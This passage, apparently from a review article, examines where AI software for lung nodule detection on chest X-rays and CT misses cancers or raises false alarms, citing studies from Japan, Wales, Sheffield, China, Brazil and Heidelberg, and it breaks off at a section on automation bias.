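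A lateral X-ray, taken from the side, often helps more. The heart no longer covers the lower lobe behind it, and the deep rear part of the lung becomes visible. The spine normally looks darker towards the diaphragm on this view, so a pale patch over the lower vertebrae suggests something in the lung beside them. The two tools that Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues tested in Ankara cannot analyse lateral X-rays, so a lateral view gives the radiologist information that such tools have not used.

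Even another frontal X-ray can reveal a hidden tumour, because small changes in posture and breathing move the structures that overlap it. In ten of the Kawasaki patients, the program marked the tumour on some X-rays but not on others. In five of the ten, structures such as the collarbone overlapped the tumour. A spot the program marked on last year's image may therefore still be a tumour, even if the program marks nothing on today's.

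Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025) describe a similar case from North Wales in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*. A 71-year-old woman's first X-ray cut off the bottom of her lungs, and the software marked nothing. A second image covered the missing part, and the software marked a possible nodule there. The radiologist reported both images as normal, and ten months later she had stage 4 lung cancer. The radiologist needs to check that the image includes the whole of both lungs before relying on a clear result.

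Software doesn't always fail in these places. In the seven-tool comparison, one tool correctly marked a nodule below the right dome of the diaphragm.

### Cancers at the hilum and the apex

The radiologist compares the left and right hila for size, paleness and outline, and looks for any new bulge. An earlier X-ray is especially useful because hila differ a lot between people but change little over time in a healthy person. Earlier images are often available. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, 84% of the 320,329 screening X-rays had at least one earlier image for comparison.

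The Kawasaki program found only three of ten hilar tumours, but other evidence suggests that software can do better than people there. *A Systematic Review*, which covers AI for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays, includes a 2020 study of Lunit's software. It was better than radiologists at finding nodules at the apex and the hilum, but had difficulty behind the heart and diaphragm. In North Wales, the software marked several hilar cancers that the original reports had missed. One patient was an 87-year-old smoker whose report described "normal hilar shadows". A CT scan 16 months later showed a hilar mass that proved to be stage 4 cancer.

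The Welsh cases can't show whether radiologists or software are better at the hilum, because Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues chose them to illustrate what software can add. Together with the Lunit result, though, they make it hard to claim that radiologists are generally better there. Radiologists and software both miss cancers at the hilum, so a radiologist who thinks one hilum looks too full should not dismiss that suspicion because the software marked nothing.

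The apex, or top of the lung, is hard to check because the collarbone and first rib cross it and old scars are common there. On the X-ray of a 63-year-old Welsh woman who had never smoked, the software gave "fibrosis" (scarring) at the left apex as its main finding and a nodule as its second. The report called the X-ray normal. More than five years later, a CT scan showed a tumour there. Scars usually stay the same for years, so growth since an earlier X-ray is the main warning sign. If there is no earlier X-ray, a CT scan can usually show whether the shadow contains a lump.

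### Blocked airways and cancers that look like pneumonia

The Kawasaki program missed a 4 cm tumour that had grown inside an airway. It exceeded the program's size limit, partly overlapped the heart and ran parallel to a blood vessel. The tumour and the collapsed lung around it together did not form a circle. Any one of these features alone might have caused the miss.

A radiologist usually finds airway-blocking tumours indirectly, by looking for lung that has lost volume. A fissure may have moved, one side of the diaphragm may be higher than before, or the heart may have shifted towards the smaller lung. Of the 22 visible cancers that the Samsung software missed in Sheffield, four appeared as collapse beyond a blocked airway. An earlier X-ray shows whether the collapse is new, and CT can show what is blocking the airway.

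The software often marks cancers that look like pneumonia but gives them the wrong label. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compared software with radiologists on chest X-rays, reports that the software often labelled poorly defined lung masses as pneumonia. It also missed some nodules because it labelled them as pneumonia.

A radiologist often can't tell pneumonia from cancer on a single image, but pneumonia normally clears over several weeks, while a cancer stays or grows. The radiologist therefore looks for an earlier X-ray with the same shadow, asks whether the patient had a fever, and recommends a repeat X-ray after treatment. Two of the 22 visible misses in Sheffield were persistent consolidation, meaning air spaces that stayed filled, which software can't identify as persistent from one image.

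The report and the software can also make the same mistake. An 84-year-old man in North Wales had an X-ray that both described as showing consolidation, and nobody arranged further imaging. The software had also listed a possible nodule on the right as a secondary finding. Fifteen months later, a CT scan showed a large mass in his right lung, by then a stage 4 cancer.

Tumours against the pleura are easiest to see where the X-rays run along the chest wall, because there they form a bump on its edge. The same tumour may be only a faint patch when seen face-on, but a lateral view may show it side-on. *Navigating the Spectrum* reports that nodules marked by the software were not always easy to tell from pleural plaques, which are harmless areas of thickening. Fluid around the lung can hide a tumour completely, and in two of the Sheffield misses, the signs the software didn't mark included fluid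 caused by cancer.

Most purely hazy cancers can't be detected on X-rays. In Kawasaki, doctors and the software both missed all 18 adenocarcinomas in situ. A second X-ray view is unlikely to help much, so patients whose risk is high enough to justify looking for these cancers need a CT scan.

The average human reader is still no better than software at finding nodules on X-rays. In the Japanese screening study, three programs found 63–77% of suspicious lesions, while the physicians who did the first reading found 59%. The study counted only lesions that the screening service's readers had already referred for further tests, so it left out any cancers that only software could see. The programs' detection rate fell as the lesions became fainter, most steeply between "subtle" and "very subtle". A radiologist checking an image the software calls clear should expect to find some cancers that the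 software missed, and to overlook some that a different program would have found.

### Reports written by vision-language models

Vision-language models write text about an image, so a missed nodule appears as an omission in the text, not as an unmarked image. In August 2026, Mizuho Nishio of Kobe University and colleagues published a test of six such models. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports that the team used 247 X-rays from a Japanese collection, 154 with one nodule each and 93 with none. CT had confirmed the nodules, which averaged 17 mm across. The team asked five models for a concise report and gave the sixth, CheXpert Plus, only the image. Two radiologists judged whether each text reported a nodule.

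The table gives the results as counts, which follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Reported a nodule when there was one (of 154) | Reported a nodule when there was none (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27%) | 27 (29%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 12 (8%) | 11 (12%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 8 (5%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (1%) | 4 (4%) |

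The models tested in the preprint *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* had low sensitivity, and only RadVLM and MedGemma reported nodules more often on X-rays that had them than on X-rays that did not. Even these two missed most nodules. LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often on X-rays without them. GPT-4o-mini reported them equally often on both kinds. The models did better on obvious nodules than on subtle ones.

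The models were asked for a general report, not whether there was a nodule. A more specific question might have produced better answers. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the study can't show how the best models of late 2026 would do. It also didn't include dedicated nodule software or human readers for comparison. It does show that a fluent report that mentions no nodule can be worthless as evidence that the lungs are clear. Specialised training didn't guarantee better results, since four of the six models were made for medical images.

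### Faint nodules on CT

CT removes the overlap that hides many cancers on X-rays, so it has different blind spots. In *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial products, from United Imaging and GE, on 150 low-dose CT scans from two Chinese hospitals. Three experienced radiologists had first chosen the most significant nodule in each scan. United Imaging's product missed 19 of these nodules (12.7%) and GE's missed 22 (14.7%).

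Almost all of the difficulty was with ground-glass nodules, the purely hazy kind. Adding the two hospitals' results together gives the following picture.

| Missed nodules | United Imaging | GE |
|---|---|---|
| Purely hazy (46) | 17 (37%) | 17 (37%) |
| All others (104) | 2 (2%) | 5 (5%) |
| Total (150) | 19 (12.7%) | 22 (14.7%) |

The overall miss rates therefore depend on the share of nodules that are hazy, which was 31% in this study. If only 10% had been hazy, the same products would have missed about 5% and 8% of all nodules. A hospital using these results should look at the 37% figure.

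CT software and radiologists measure density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The hazy nodules that the software missed had average densities between −727 and −741 HU, depending on the product and hospital. Healthy inflated lung is often around −850 HU, so these nodules look very similar to it on the screen. Liang and colleagues conclude that both products share a "−730 HU blind spot" and suggest that detection fails below about −700 HU.

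The data do not show that the software fails below a particular density. The team measured density only in the nodules that the software missed. Each product found 29 other hazy nodules, and if those also averaged −730 HU, density would not explain why the software found some and missed others. The missed nodules ranged from −842 to −574 HU, so some were well above the supposed threshold. To establish a threshold, the team would have had to measure all 46 hazy nodules and show that the share missed rises sharply at some density, while allowing for size, since small nodules are harder to find at any density.

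The measurements may be imprecise. The method required each measured area to cover at least 70% of the nodule while staying at least 1 mm from its edge. A round nodule can meet both requirements only if it is more than about 12 mm across, and many nodules in the study must have been smaller.

The software may also be out of date. The version number of the United Imaging product appears to include a date in November 2019, and GE's product combined older hand-designed filters with deep learning. Many of the nodules had no biopsy, so the study's results cover missed nodules, and the number of missed cancers is unknown. The patients were 48 on average, younger than most people screened for lung cancer.

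Low contrast is still a plausible reason for misses, and a 37% miss rate for hazy nodules is high enough to matter. But a radiologist should not treat −730 HU, or any other number from this study, as a cutoff.

The radiologist searches for faint nodules on thin slices and adjusts the window, the range of densities shown as shades from black to white. Liang and colleagues used a common setting 1,500 HU wide. At that width, a nodule at −730 HU and lung at −850 HU differ by only 8% of the range from black to white. Halving the width doubles the difference. An earlier scan helps the radiologist interpret a hazy spot, because inflammation often disappears within months while an early adenocarcinoma persists.

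Liang and colleagues say that human vision is still better than software at detecting faint changes. Their study could not test this because it used the radiologists' joint verdict as the reference standard, so by definition the radiologists could not miss a nodule.

*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, a study from the University of Yamanashi in Japan that tested two other products on 5 mm slices, suggests the opposite. Its 353 nodules and masses included 34 that were at least partly hazy. The published odds ratios imply that Fujifilm's product found 28 of the 34 and that a radiologist with 19 years' experience found 25. In one patient, both products marked a purely hazy nodule that both radiologists had missed. Most of the hazy nodules were over 8 mm, so they may have been easier to find than those in China, but the result casts doubt on the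 idea that people are always better at finding hazy nodules.

### Nodules at the pleura and inside an airway

CT software usually begins by separating the lungs from the rest of the body, so that later steps search only the lungs. A solid nodule touching the pleura can be as dense as the chest wall behind it. If the program draws the lung's edge along the inner side of the nodule, the nodule ends up outside the search area. Lowering the operating threshold can't fix this, because the detection step never scores the nodule.

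Liang and colleagues show one such nodule, part-solid and attached to the pleura in the right upper lobe, which both products missed. They say the faulty lung outline was probably the cause. The radiologist can look for bumps along the inner surface of the chest wall. The radiologist can also view the scan in other planes, where a bump that looked like a rib or a fold may turn out to be a nodule.

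It's not clear how common this failure is. In the Yamanashi study, 127 of the 353 nodules lay next to the pleura. The second product, from Plusman, found about 76% of these and 82% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fujifilm's product showed no clear drop for nodules next to the pleura. Modern software may have largely solved the problem, although the Yamanashi team excluded another 13 nodules because they belonged to the pleura itself.

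Software can also miss a tumour inside an airway, because on a single slice the tumour can look like a blood vessel cut across or part of the airway's wall. GE's product missed two central solid nodules, and Liang and colleagues attributed both misses to this resemblance. Low contrast was probably not the cause, since solid nodules stand out strongly from air. The radiologist follows each large airway from slice to slice, starting at the windpipe, and checks that the dark channel continues. Mucus can also block the channel, but it has often moved or cleared by a later scan, while a tumour remains.

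In Yamanashi, Fujifilm's product found about 82% of central nodules, against 92% of those further out. Central nodules were also harder for the more experienced radiologist to find. Here too, a second look helps only if the radiologist searches differently from the first time, for instance by tracing the airways.

### Masses, cysts and crowded scans

The software's misses on CT include some surprisingly large masses. In Yamanashi, Plusman's product found only about 11 of the 20 masses of 3 cm or more, while one of the radiologists found all 20. The team suspects that developers trained the software mainly on screening scans with small, single nodules in the outer lung, and that it therefore mistakes a large tumour for an organ or consolidation. The study didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results from Sheffield, where a different company's X-ray software also missed masses. A radiologist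 who looks at the scan can correct these misses more easily than any others.

Plusman's product also did worse in patients with ten or more nodules, finding about 76% of their nodules compared with 83% in other patients. But the 138 nodules in the first group came from only six people, so one or two unusual patients could have caused the difference. If the difference is real, radiologists should not assume that many marks on a scan mean the software has found every nodule. A missed nodule may matter if surgeons plan to remove what they believe is a single tumour.

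There is very little evidence on cancers in the walls of cysts. The Yamanashi scans included seven abnormal cysts. Fujifilm's product marked five of them and Plusman's marked four. One of the seven was a cancer that both radiologists saw and both products missed. With so few cases, chance could explain the lower detection rates, but a program trained to find solid, round nodules may also fail to recognise a crescent of tissue beside a pocket of air. The radiologist checks the whole wall of each cyst for uneven thickening or a lump, and compares it with earlier scans. A wall that has thickened since an earlier scan is more worrying than one that has always been irregular.

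Neither study gives a detection rate for cancers that look like pneumonia on CT. Liang and colleagues excluded patients with extensive consolidation. The Yamanashi study included eight nodules associated with consolidation, which the more experienced radiologist was far less likely to find than other nodules. The software's detection rate showed no comparable drop, so it may help radiologists notice a nodule beside an area of pneumonia. But when the cancer itself appears as consolidation, there may be no nodule for the software to mark. As with X-rays, the radiologist has to check whether the area has cleared since an earlier scan.

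### Would the missed nodules have caused harm?

Some of the nodules that software misses would never have made the patient ill. Liang and colleagues raise this objection to their own findings. They cite a long-term Japanese study led by Kakinuma and guidelines from the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, as evidence that hazy nodules of 5 mm or less often hardly grow. Finding one can lead to years of scans, anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary operation. The objection is strong for these very small nodules, and a radiologist has little reason to search hard for them.

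Larger hazy nodules are harder to judge. Liang and colleagues cite a malignancy rate of up to 34% for hazy nodules that persist, compared with 7% for solid ones, and five-year survival close to 100% after surgeons remove such early cancers. The survival figure alone is not a strong argument for finding them, because it would be just as high if many of the cancers had been harmless to begin with. In the screening study of men aged 70 and over, only one of 31 cancers came from a purely hazy nodule.

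Some evidence suggests that software misses the less dangerous tumours more often. In Kawasaki, the invasive part averaged 1.2 cm in the tumours the software missed and 2.5 cm in those it found. But this seems to be a side effect of size and contrast, and it doesn't reliably protect patients. One missed tumour, a 1.7 cm cancer overlapping the collarbone, had already spread to nearby lymph nodes.

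Liang and colleagues do not report how large the missed hazy nodules were or what became of them, so it is unclear how many of the 17 that each product missed needed attention. The objection is a good reason to be cautious about treating faint nodules, but a weaker reason to leave them undetected. A radiologist who notices a 9 mm hazy nodule can recommend a follow-up scan, with treatment only if the nodule grows or develops a solid part. If nobody notices the nodule, the patient may not have that scan.

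## Checking a finding the software flags

When the software marks a spot, the radiologist has to work out what caused the mark. It makes sense to ask first whether the mark sits on a real structure, then whether that structure is in the lung, whether it is new, whether its features show it is benign, and finally whether it needs follow-up. The quick questions come first so that the radiologist doesn't spend time measuring a structure outside the lung, such as a nipple, or working out its growth rate.

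A radiologist can dismiss many false marks after the first two questions. In Sheffield's first test, the Samsung software flagged 943 X-rays without a confirmed cancer. Maiter and colleagues attributed 69.9% of these false alarms to normal anatomy, 31.2% to benign disease and 4.8% to technical factors. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some X-rays had more than one cause. Only 7.8% of the 943 were described as abnormal in the original reports.

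### Marks on things outside the lung

A chest X-ray flattens the chest into a single image, so something in front of or behind the lung can look like a nodule inside it. This is less common on CT, but it can still happen.

| Source of the mark | How the radiologist recognises it |
|---|---|
| Nipple | It lies low on the lung, often with a matching shadow on the other side. A repeat X-ray with small markers on the nipples settles the question. |
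| End of the first rib | It lies near the top of the lung, where the rib meets its cartilage. The radiologist follows the rib to the spot and compares the other side. |
| Old fracture or dense spot in a rib | It stays on the line of the rib in every view. |
| Vessel seen end-on, or vessels that cross or fork | Other vessels lead into the spot. On CT it continues as a tube from slice to slice, whereas a nodule begins and ends. |
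| Pacemaker, catheter or implant | It has a regular, man-made outline, and the patient's history explains it. |
| Fat or a bone spur pressing into the lung (CT) | Another plane shows that it joins the chest wall or the spine. |

Most of the X-ray examples come from Sheffield. *Navigating the Spectrum* adds catheters and port needles, and notes that radiologists seldom make these mistakes. On CT, the two products in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* wrongly marked forks in blood vessels and a joint between a rib and the breastbone. Bone spurs and fat were among the main causes of 56 false nodules in *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* (2021). Devices don't cause false marks in every program. In the North Wales cases, Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues found none from heart-monitor leads,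 breastbone wires or nipple markers.

*Pulmonale Rundherde und Pneumonie* (Frauenfelder and Landsmann, 2022), a German-language guide for young radiologists, describes three general tests for an unfamiliar shadow on an X-ray. A side view can show that the shadow comes from the breast or the skin. A nodule surrounded by lung has a complete outline, while the outline of a false nodule fades on one side. A shadow that touches the pleura meets it at a sharp angle if it is inside the lung and at a shallow angle if it is outside.

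The guide also advises radiologists to assume that a spot visible in only one view is a false alarm. That advice is risky for a spot the software flags, because the heart, diaphragm or bones can hide a real tumour in one of the two views. A CT scan resolves any remaining doubt.

Bone can also make a flagged finding hard to check. *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected* (Hwang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 71-year-old woman whose X-ray scored 17% for a nodule, just above the 15% threshold. A CT scan showed a harmless dense spot inside her fourth rib. But in North Wales, software marked a spot behind the shoulder blade and ribs of an 85-year-old man whose X-ray had originally been reported as normal. Six months later, with the shoulder blade out of the way, both the report and the software identified a suspected nodule on that side.

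### Infection, mucus and fluid

The software sometimes marks a real change in the lung that is not a nodule. Van den Berk, Jacobs and colleagues ran a university-built program on the scans of 870 emergency patients in Amsterdam (*An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT*, 2024). The program marked part of a pneumonia, a plug of mucus in a widened airway and a thickened piece of pleura between two lobes.

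Pneumonia usually affects a wider area than the mark covers, but some cancers look the same, so a repeat image after treatment is still necessary. Mucus tends to move or clear. It caused most of the false marks in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans* (2025), where the program also marked breathing tubes and the back wall of the windpipe bulging inwards. Fluid trapped in a fissure can look like a mass on a frontal X-ray, but it lies along the fissure and disappears when the fluid drains.

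Other abnormalities on the same X-ray can help a radiologist judge whether a flagged finding is cancer. Hwang and colleagues found that high Lunit INSIGHT CXR scores for consolidation and fluid were associated with active infection, and high scores for fibrosis with old scars. Among patients with a real nodule, cancer was more common when the software found nothing else (5 of 14) than when it found other abnormalities too (3 of 37). This is weak evidence because there were only eight cancers, and a patient can have both scars and a tumour.

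### Old scars, calcium and lymph nodes

An earlier image is the quickest way to find out whether a spot is new. In Sheffield, 58.5% of the reports mentioned a comparison with earlier images. In Amsterdam, only 37% of the patients had an earlier chest CT. Even with an earlier image, slow growth is hard to see. When a nodule doubles in volume, its diameter increases by only 26%, so a 6 mm nodule becomes 7.6 mm across. Two people measuring the same nodule by hand can differ by about that much, according to the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's recommendations (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2025, *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*).

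Scars often form irregular bands with lines running into the surrounding lung. Granulomas are small lumps that the body forms around an infection such as tuberculosis, and they often fill with calcium. On CT, calcium at the centre of a nodule, throughout it or in popcorn-like clumps suggests a benign cause. Frauenfelder and Landsmann warn that some lung cancers also contain calcium, so its presence alone does not rule out cancer.

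A nodule with fat in it is usually a hamartoma, a benign growth. Fat measures between −40 and −120 Hounsfield units (HU). *ESR Essentials* (2025) shows a nodule with an average of −49 HU and a standard deviation of only 8 HU. The small deviation suggests fat, because readings from a mixture of air and soft tissue could have the same average but would vary far more.

Lymph nodes inside the lung are among the most common mimics of lung cancer on CT. Nodules beside a fissure, many of them lymph nodes, make up as many as 28% of the nodules found in screening. Snoeckx and colleagues describe the typical node as solid, smooth and oval, lens-shaped or triangular. It is under 1 cm across, within 1 cm of the pleura and below the point where the windpipe divides. Growth doesn't distinguish these nodes from cancers, because they can grow just as fast. The Amsterdam program marked one that an emergency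 radiologist had also reported as needing follow-up.

A lymph-node shape that would reassure a radiologist in a healthy smoker should not do so in a patient with breast cancer. In *Prediction of Metastasis in Small Pulmonary Oligonodules Detected in Breast Cancer Patients*, 15 of 43 nodules beside a fissure were metastases (35%), compared with 48 of 206 elsewhere in the lungs (23%). These percentages are uncertain because doctors identified most of the metastases from CT, not biopsy. *A 10-Year Comprehensive, Single-Center, Retrospective Analysis on Juxtapleural Nodules* (2026) also describes earlier cancer as a reason such nodules are hard to classify.

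Even without such a history, a nodule's appearance can be misleading. *The role of radiological imaging in differentiating malignant and benign pulmonary nodules* (2026) shows a 7 mm inflammatory nodule with the spiky edge typical of cancer, and a malignant nodule that looked benign.

### Nodules too small to follow

Many real nodules are so unlikely to be cancer that following them would do more harm than good. In 2017, the Fleischner Society raised its minimum size for following nodules found by chance from 4 to 6 mm. The aim was to avoid following nodules with less than a 1% chance of being cancer, according to *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (2025). Under the European screening recommendations, a solid nodule under 100 cubic millimetres, or about 6 mm across, can wait for the next yearly scan if it has no suspicious features. But a new nodule needs another scan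 after three months if it measures 4 mm or more.

A small nodule can still be cancer. *Guidelines for the management of pulmonary nodules detected by low-dose CT*, from the Japanese Society of CT Screening, shows an adenocarcinoma that measured 2.5 mm on a first scan and 7 mm a year later. That patient was already due for another scan. A patient whose nodule is found by chance may not have another, so the radiologist has more reason to look closely for a spiky edge or other suspicious feature before leaving the nodule alone.

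The software's measurement also needs checking. *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (dos Santos, Teles and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software drew a poor outline around 86 of the 784 nodules it found (11%). Nearly all of these were solid, and most lay against the pleura. Software sometimes includes neighbouring tissue in such outlines, and a small error has a large effect on volume. A nodule 5.5 mm across has a volume of about 87 cubic millimetres. If the outline makes it 6.6 mm across, the calculated volume rises to about 150 cubic millimetres, and the patient has an extra scan as a result.

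### What studies count as a false positive

A false positive can mean that there is no nodule, that the nodule is benign, or that it is too small to matter. Studies use different definitions, so their false-positive counts are hard to compare.

In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the number of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined. Lunit's software checked the X-rays of 14,563 outpatients in South Korea who had come for reasons such as heart checks or planned surgery. It flagged unexpected nodules in 152 of them, and 73 had enough follow-up to establish the cause. Of those 73, 22 had no nodule, and the software had flagged something else, such as bone, vessels or fluid. Another 36 had old scars or granulomas.

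| What counts as a correct flag | Correct flags (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Any real nodule | 51 (70%) |
| Cancer or active infection | 13 (18%) |
| Any cancer | 8 (11%) |
| Cancer that started in the lung | 5 (7%) |

The team counted any real nodule as a true positive, the definition most favorable to the software. It also counted one patient with fluid in a fissure as a true positive, but treated other fluid around the lungs as a false alarm. The omission of 79 patients is a bigger problem, because doctors may have followed up the more worrying nodules first, in which case 11% overestimates the cancer rate among flagged patients.

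Van den Berk and colleagues used a much stricter definition. Three chest radiologists reviewed the Amsterdam program's 1,862 marks, and a mark counted as correct only if at least two of them thought the nodule needed follow-up. Only 104 marks (5.6%) met this definition, as did only 18 of the 59 nodules that the emergency radiologists had reported for follow-up.

A mark on a real nodule can be counted as a false positive if the nodule is smaller than the study's size limit. In the Yamanashi study of 5 mm slices, Plusman's product marked nodules of 2 mm or more, but the reference standard included only solid nodules of at least 3 mm and hazy ones of at least 5 mm. A correctly marked 2 mm nodule would apparently have counted as an error, so some of the product's eight false marks per scan may have been real nodules. The published results don't show how many.

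### The Brazilian screening scans

Dos Santos and colleagues ran their software on 779 low-dose CT scans of heavy smokers, taken in São Paulo in 2013 and 2014. Two chest radiologists read the same scans without seeing the software's results and agreed on a Lung-RADS category for each. Lung-RADS is an American scale that runs from 1 (no nodule, or only clearly benign ones) to 4 (suspicious), and categories 3 and 4 counted as positive.

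| | Software positive | Software negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts positive | 136 | 11 | 147 |
| Experts negative | 136 | 496 | 632 |
| Total | 272 | 507 | 779 |

The software flagged 93% of the scans that the experts considered positive, but they considered half of the scans it flagged to be negative. The reference standard was the experts' reading, not whether the patient had cancer, so the 136 scans that only the software flagged may not be errors.

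Most of these disagreements were probably about how much a nodule mattered. In 126 of the 136 false alarms, the experts had chosen category 2, for nodules that are small or look benign. Only ten were in category 1, for scans where the experts saw nothing worth grading. The table compares scans rather than individual nodules, so the software may sometimes have flagged a different spot from the one the experts saw.

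Nine of the people screened had lung cancer, and the software and the experts both flagged all nine. If only cancer counts as a true positive, 263 of the software's 272 positives were false (97%), as were 138 of the experts' 147 (94%). *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) instead defines the false-positive rate as the share of people without cancer who have a positive scan. By that definition, the rates in Brazil were 34% for the software and 18% for the experts. The software's false-positive rate could therefore be reported as 97%, 50% or 34%, depending on the definition.

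None of the nine cancers was among the scans that only the software flagged. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody reports systematically investigating those people, so a slow-growing cancer could have gone unnoticed. Dos Santos and colleagues call for research into what such nodules turn out to be.

Individual cases also show why neither the software's reading nor the radiologists' is a perfect standard. According to the paper's discussion, the software missed no scan that the radiologists put in category 4, but the paper's table includes one that the software put in category 1. A later PET-CT scan showed no abnormality in that lesion, which had not changed after a year, so the radiologists may have raised a false alarm. In another case, the software flagged suspected cancer in a patient who had tuberculosis. This was a false alarm for cancer, but the patient still needed treatment.

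### Scores for malignancy

Developers build CT software that scores malignancy by training a network on nodules they know turned out to be cancerous or benign. For a new nodule, the network analyses the part of the scan around it, sometimes with a few details about the patient, and calculates the risk of cancer.

In *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues (2026) tested three products on nodules found by chance in 374 patients in Heidelberg. Siemens's product finds and measures nodules. Coreline's also assigns a Lung-RADS category, based largely on a nodule's size and type. Optellum's gives a malignancy score, and the team treated scores above 7 as high risk. Siemens's product found 94% of the nodules and Coreline's found 96%. The next table compares how well Coreline's categories, Optellum's scores and Lung-RADS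 categories based on the original radiology reports separated 189 cancers from 185 benign nodules.

| Method | Cancers rated high risk (of 189) | Benign nodules rated high risk (of 185) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 180 | 109 | 0.76 |
| Coreline category | 179 | 94 | 0.77 |
| Optellum score | 143 | 21 | 0.89 |

Optellum's score raised far fewer false alarms than Coreline's categories but missed more cancers, 46 compared with ten. Part of that difference comes from the cutoffs, but Optellum's higher area under the curve suggests that its score also ranks nodules better.

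The comparison was fairly easy, however. The cancers averaged 15 mm and the benign nodules 9 mm, so size alone would have separated many of them. The team counted 145 of the nodules as benign because at least two years of follow-up showed no suspicious changes, and many of these probably never looked worrying. When the team included only nodules with a biopsy or surgery result, Optellum's area under the curve fell to 0.74 and Coreline's to 0.59. These nodules are closer to the cases in which a doctor would most want help. Tokur and colleagues also cite a study that tested other commercial products on 158 nodules, all with tissue results, and found areas under the curve of only 0.57 to 0.63.

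In the Heidelberg study, 87% of the nodules that scored above 7 were cancer, but so were half of all the nodules studied. If only 5% of all the nodules had been cancer, about 26% of those scoring above 7 would have been. The study excluded purely hazy and calcified nodules, so its results don't apply to them.

A radiologist can reasonably look again or recommend quicker follow-up because of a high score. But the score can't replace the earlier checks, because a scar may score highly for the same reasons it worries a person, and a scan from ten years ago showing the same scar may be more useful than the score. A low score doesn't rule out cancer, as the 46 missed cancers show. When Snoeckx and colleagues published their recommendations in 2025, no guideline had included these deep-learning scores in its rules for managing nodules.

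### What a false alarm can cost

A false mark takes a little reading time if the radiologist recognises it as false. If the radiologist doesn't, a false mark on an X-ray will often lead to a CT scan. Frauenfelder and Landsmann give typical doses of 0.10 millisieverts for a chest X-ray, 5.5 for a standard chest CT and under 1 for a low-dose one. A standard CT delivers about 55 times as much radiation as the X-ray.

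The radiation risk to one person is still small. *From Lung Cancer Predictive Models to MULTIPREVENTion* (2026) cites COSMOS, a study of more than 5,000 people who had yearly low-dose scans for ten years. The estimated extra risk of a major cancer was 0.05%, or about one radiation-induced cancer for every 108 lung cancers found. People with false alarms carry that risk without the benefit of an early diagnosis, but one extra low-dose scan adds far less risk than ten years of yearly scans.

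Anxiety is harder to measure. Woznitza and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients find the wait between a test and its result particularly worrying, and an uncertain nodule can extend that wait by months. *Screening for lung cancer* (2025) reports that in a large US trial, the mental part of a quality-of-life score may have fallen by about 4 points six months after a positive result. Those positive results were correct, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a false alarm.

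A few false alarms lead to an invasive test. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* (2025) estimated the yearly effects of CT screening at current levels of participation. Every 1,000 people screened would have 147 false positives and 12 invasive procedures for benign disease. Nationwide, that would mean about 260,000 such procedures and 1,000 complications.

Some of these patients have surgery. *Biopsy-Proven Pulmonary Tumors Detected by LDCT* (2026) reports that 34% of the patients who had invasive procedures at a Taiwanese centre had benign lesions, most often scar tissue. It also cites a US screening study in which 38 of 260 operations to remove lung tissue (15%) were for benign disease. Some of these procedures were still useful because they found treatable infections.

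These figures are for CT screening in general. They show what can follow a false alarm, but not how many operations software adds, which depends on how many of its false marks the radiologist accepts.

### How many false marks survive the check

Radiologists probably dismiss most false marks quickly. In Amsterdam, half of the scans had no more than one mark, while ten patients had 20 or more and one had 92. Van den Berk and colleagues point out that many of the false marks were in patients with obvious disease such as pneumonia, which a radiologist can recognise at a glance without studying each mark. This is plausible, but the team did not time it. Quick dismissal also risks missing a cancer. In the LungIMPACT trial, some patients were diagnosed with lung cancer after a reviewer had judged their nodule flags false.

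Software can reduce radiologists' own false alarms. In *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, by Yoo, Lee and colleagues, five radiologists and three trainees read 519 screening X-rays, first alone and then, four weeks later, with Lunit's software. When reading alone, the radiologists sometimes mistook benign findings or overlapping shadows for suspicious nodules. The share of cancer-free cases in which they recommended a CT scan fell from 16.4% to 11.7% with the software, with no loss of sensitivity. The reading order may have contributed to the improvement, because everyone had already seen the images by the second session. Hwang and colleagues cite another X-ray study, by Jang and colleagues, in which the software made no significant difference to unnecessary CT recommendations in healthy people.

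The evidence from CT is less encouraging. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), four of the five studies that reported false positives per scan found more when radiologists used software. The review could not combine the results into a reliable estimate of the increase. In three studies in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, readers also put more nodules in the categories that require action when they used software. In one of these studies, the figures were 66% with software and 53% without. None of the three checked which nodules were cancer, so the extra ones could include early cancers as well as false alarms.

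## How wrong software output changes what radiologists decide

A radiologist has to overrule the software to dismiss a false mark or report a cancer it didn't mark. Automation bias makes this harder. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite other evidence. Researchers study it by having radiologists read the same images with and without software. They analyse the images where the software is wrong separately, because a radiologist's average results can improve even while their results on those images get worse.

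### Invented results on 90 chest X-rays

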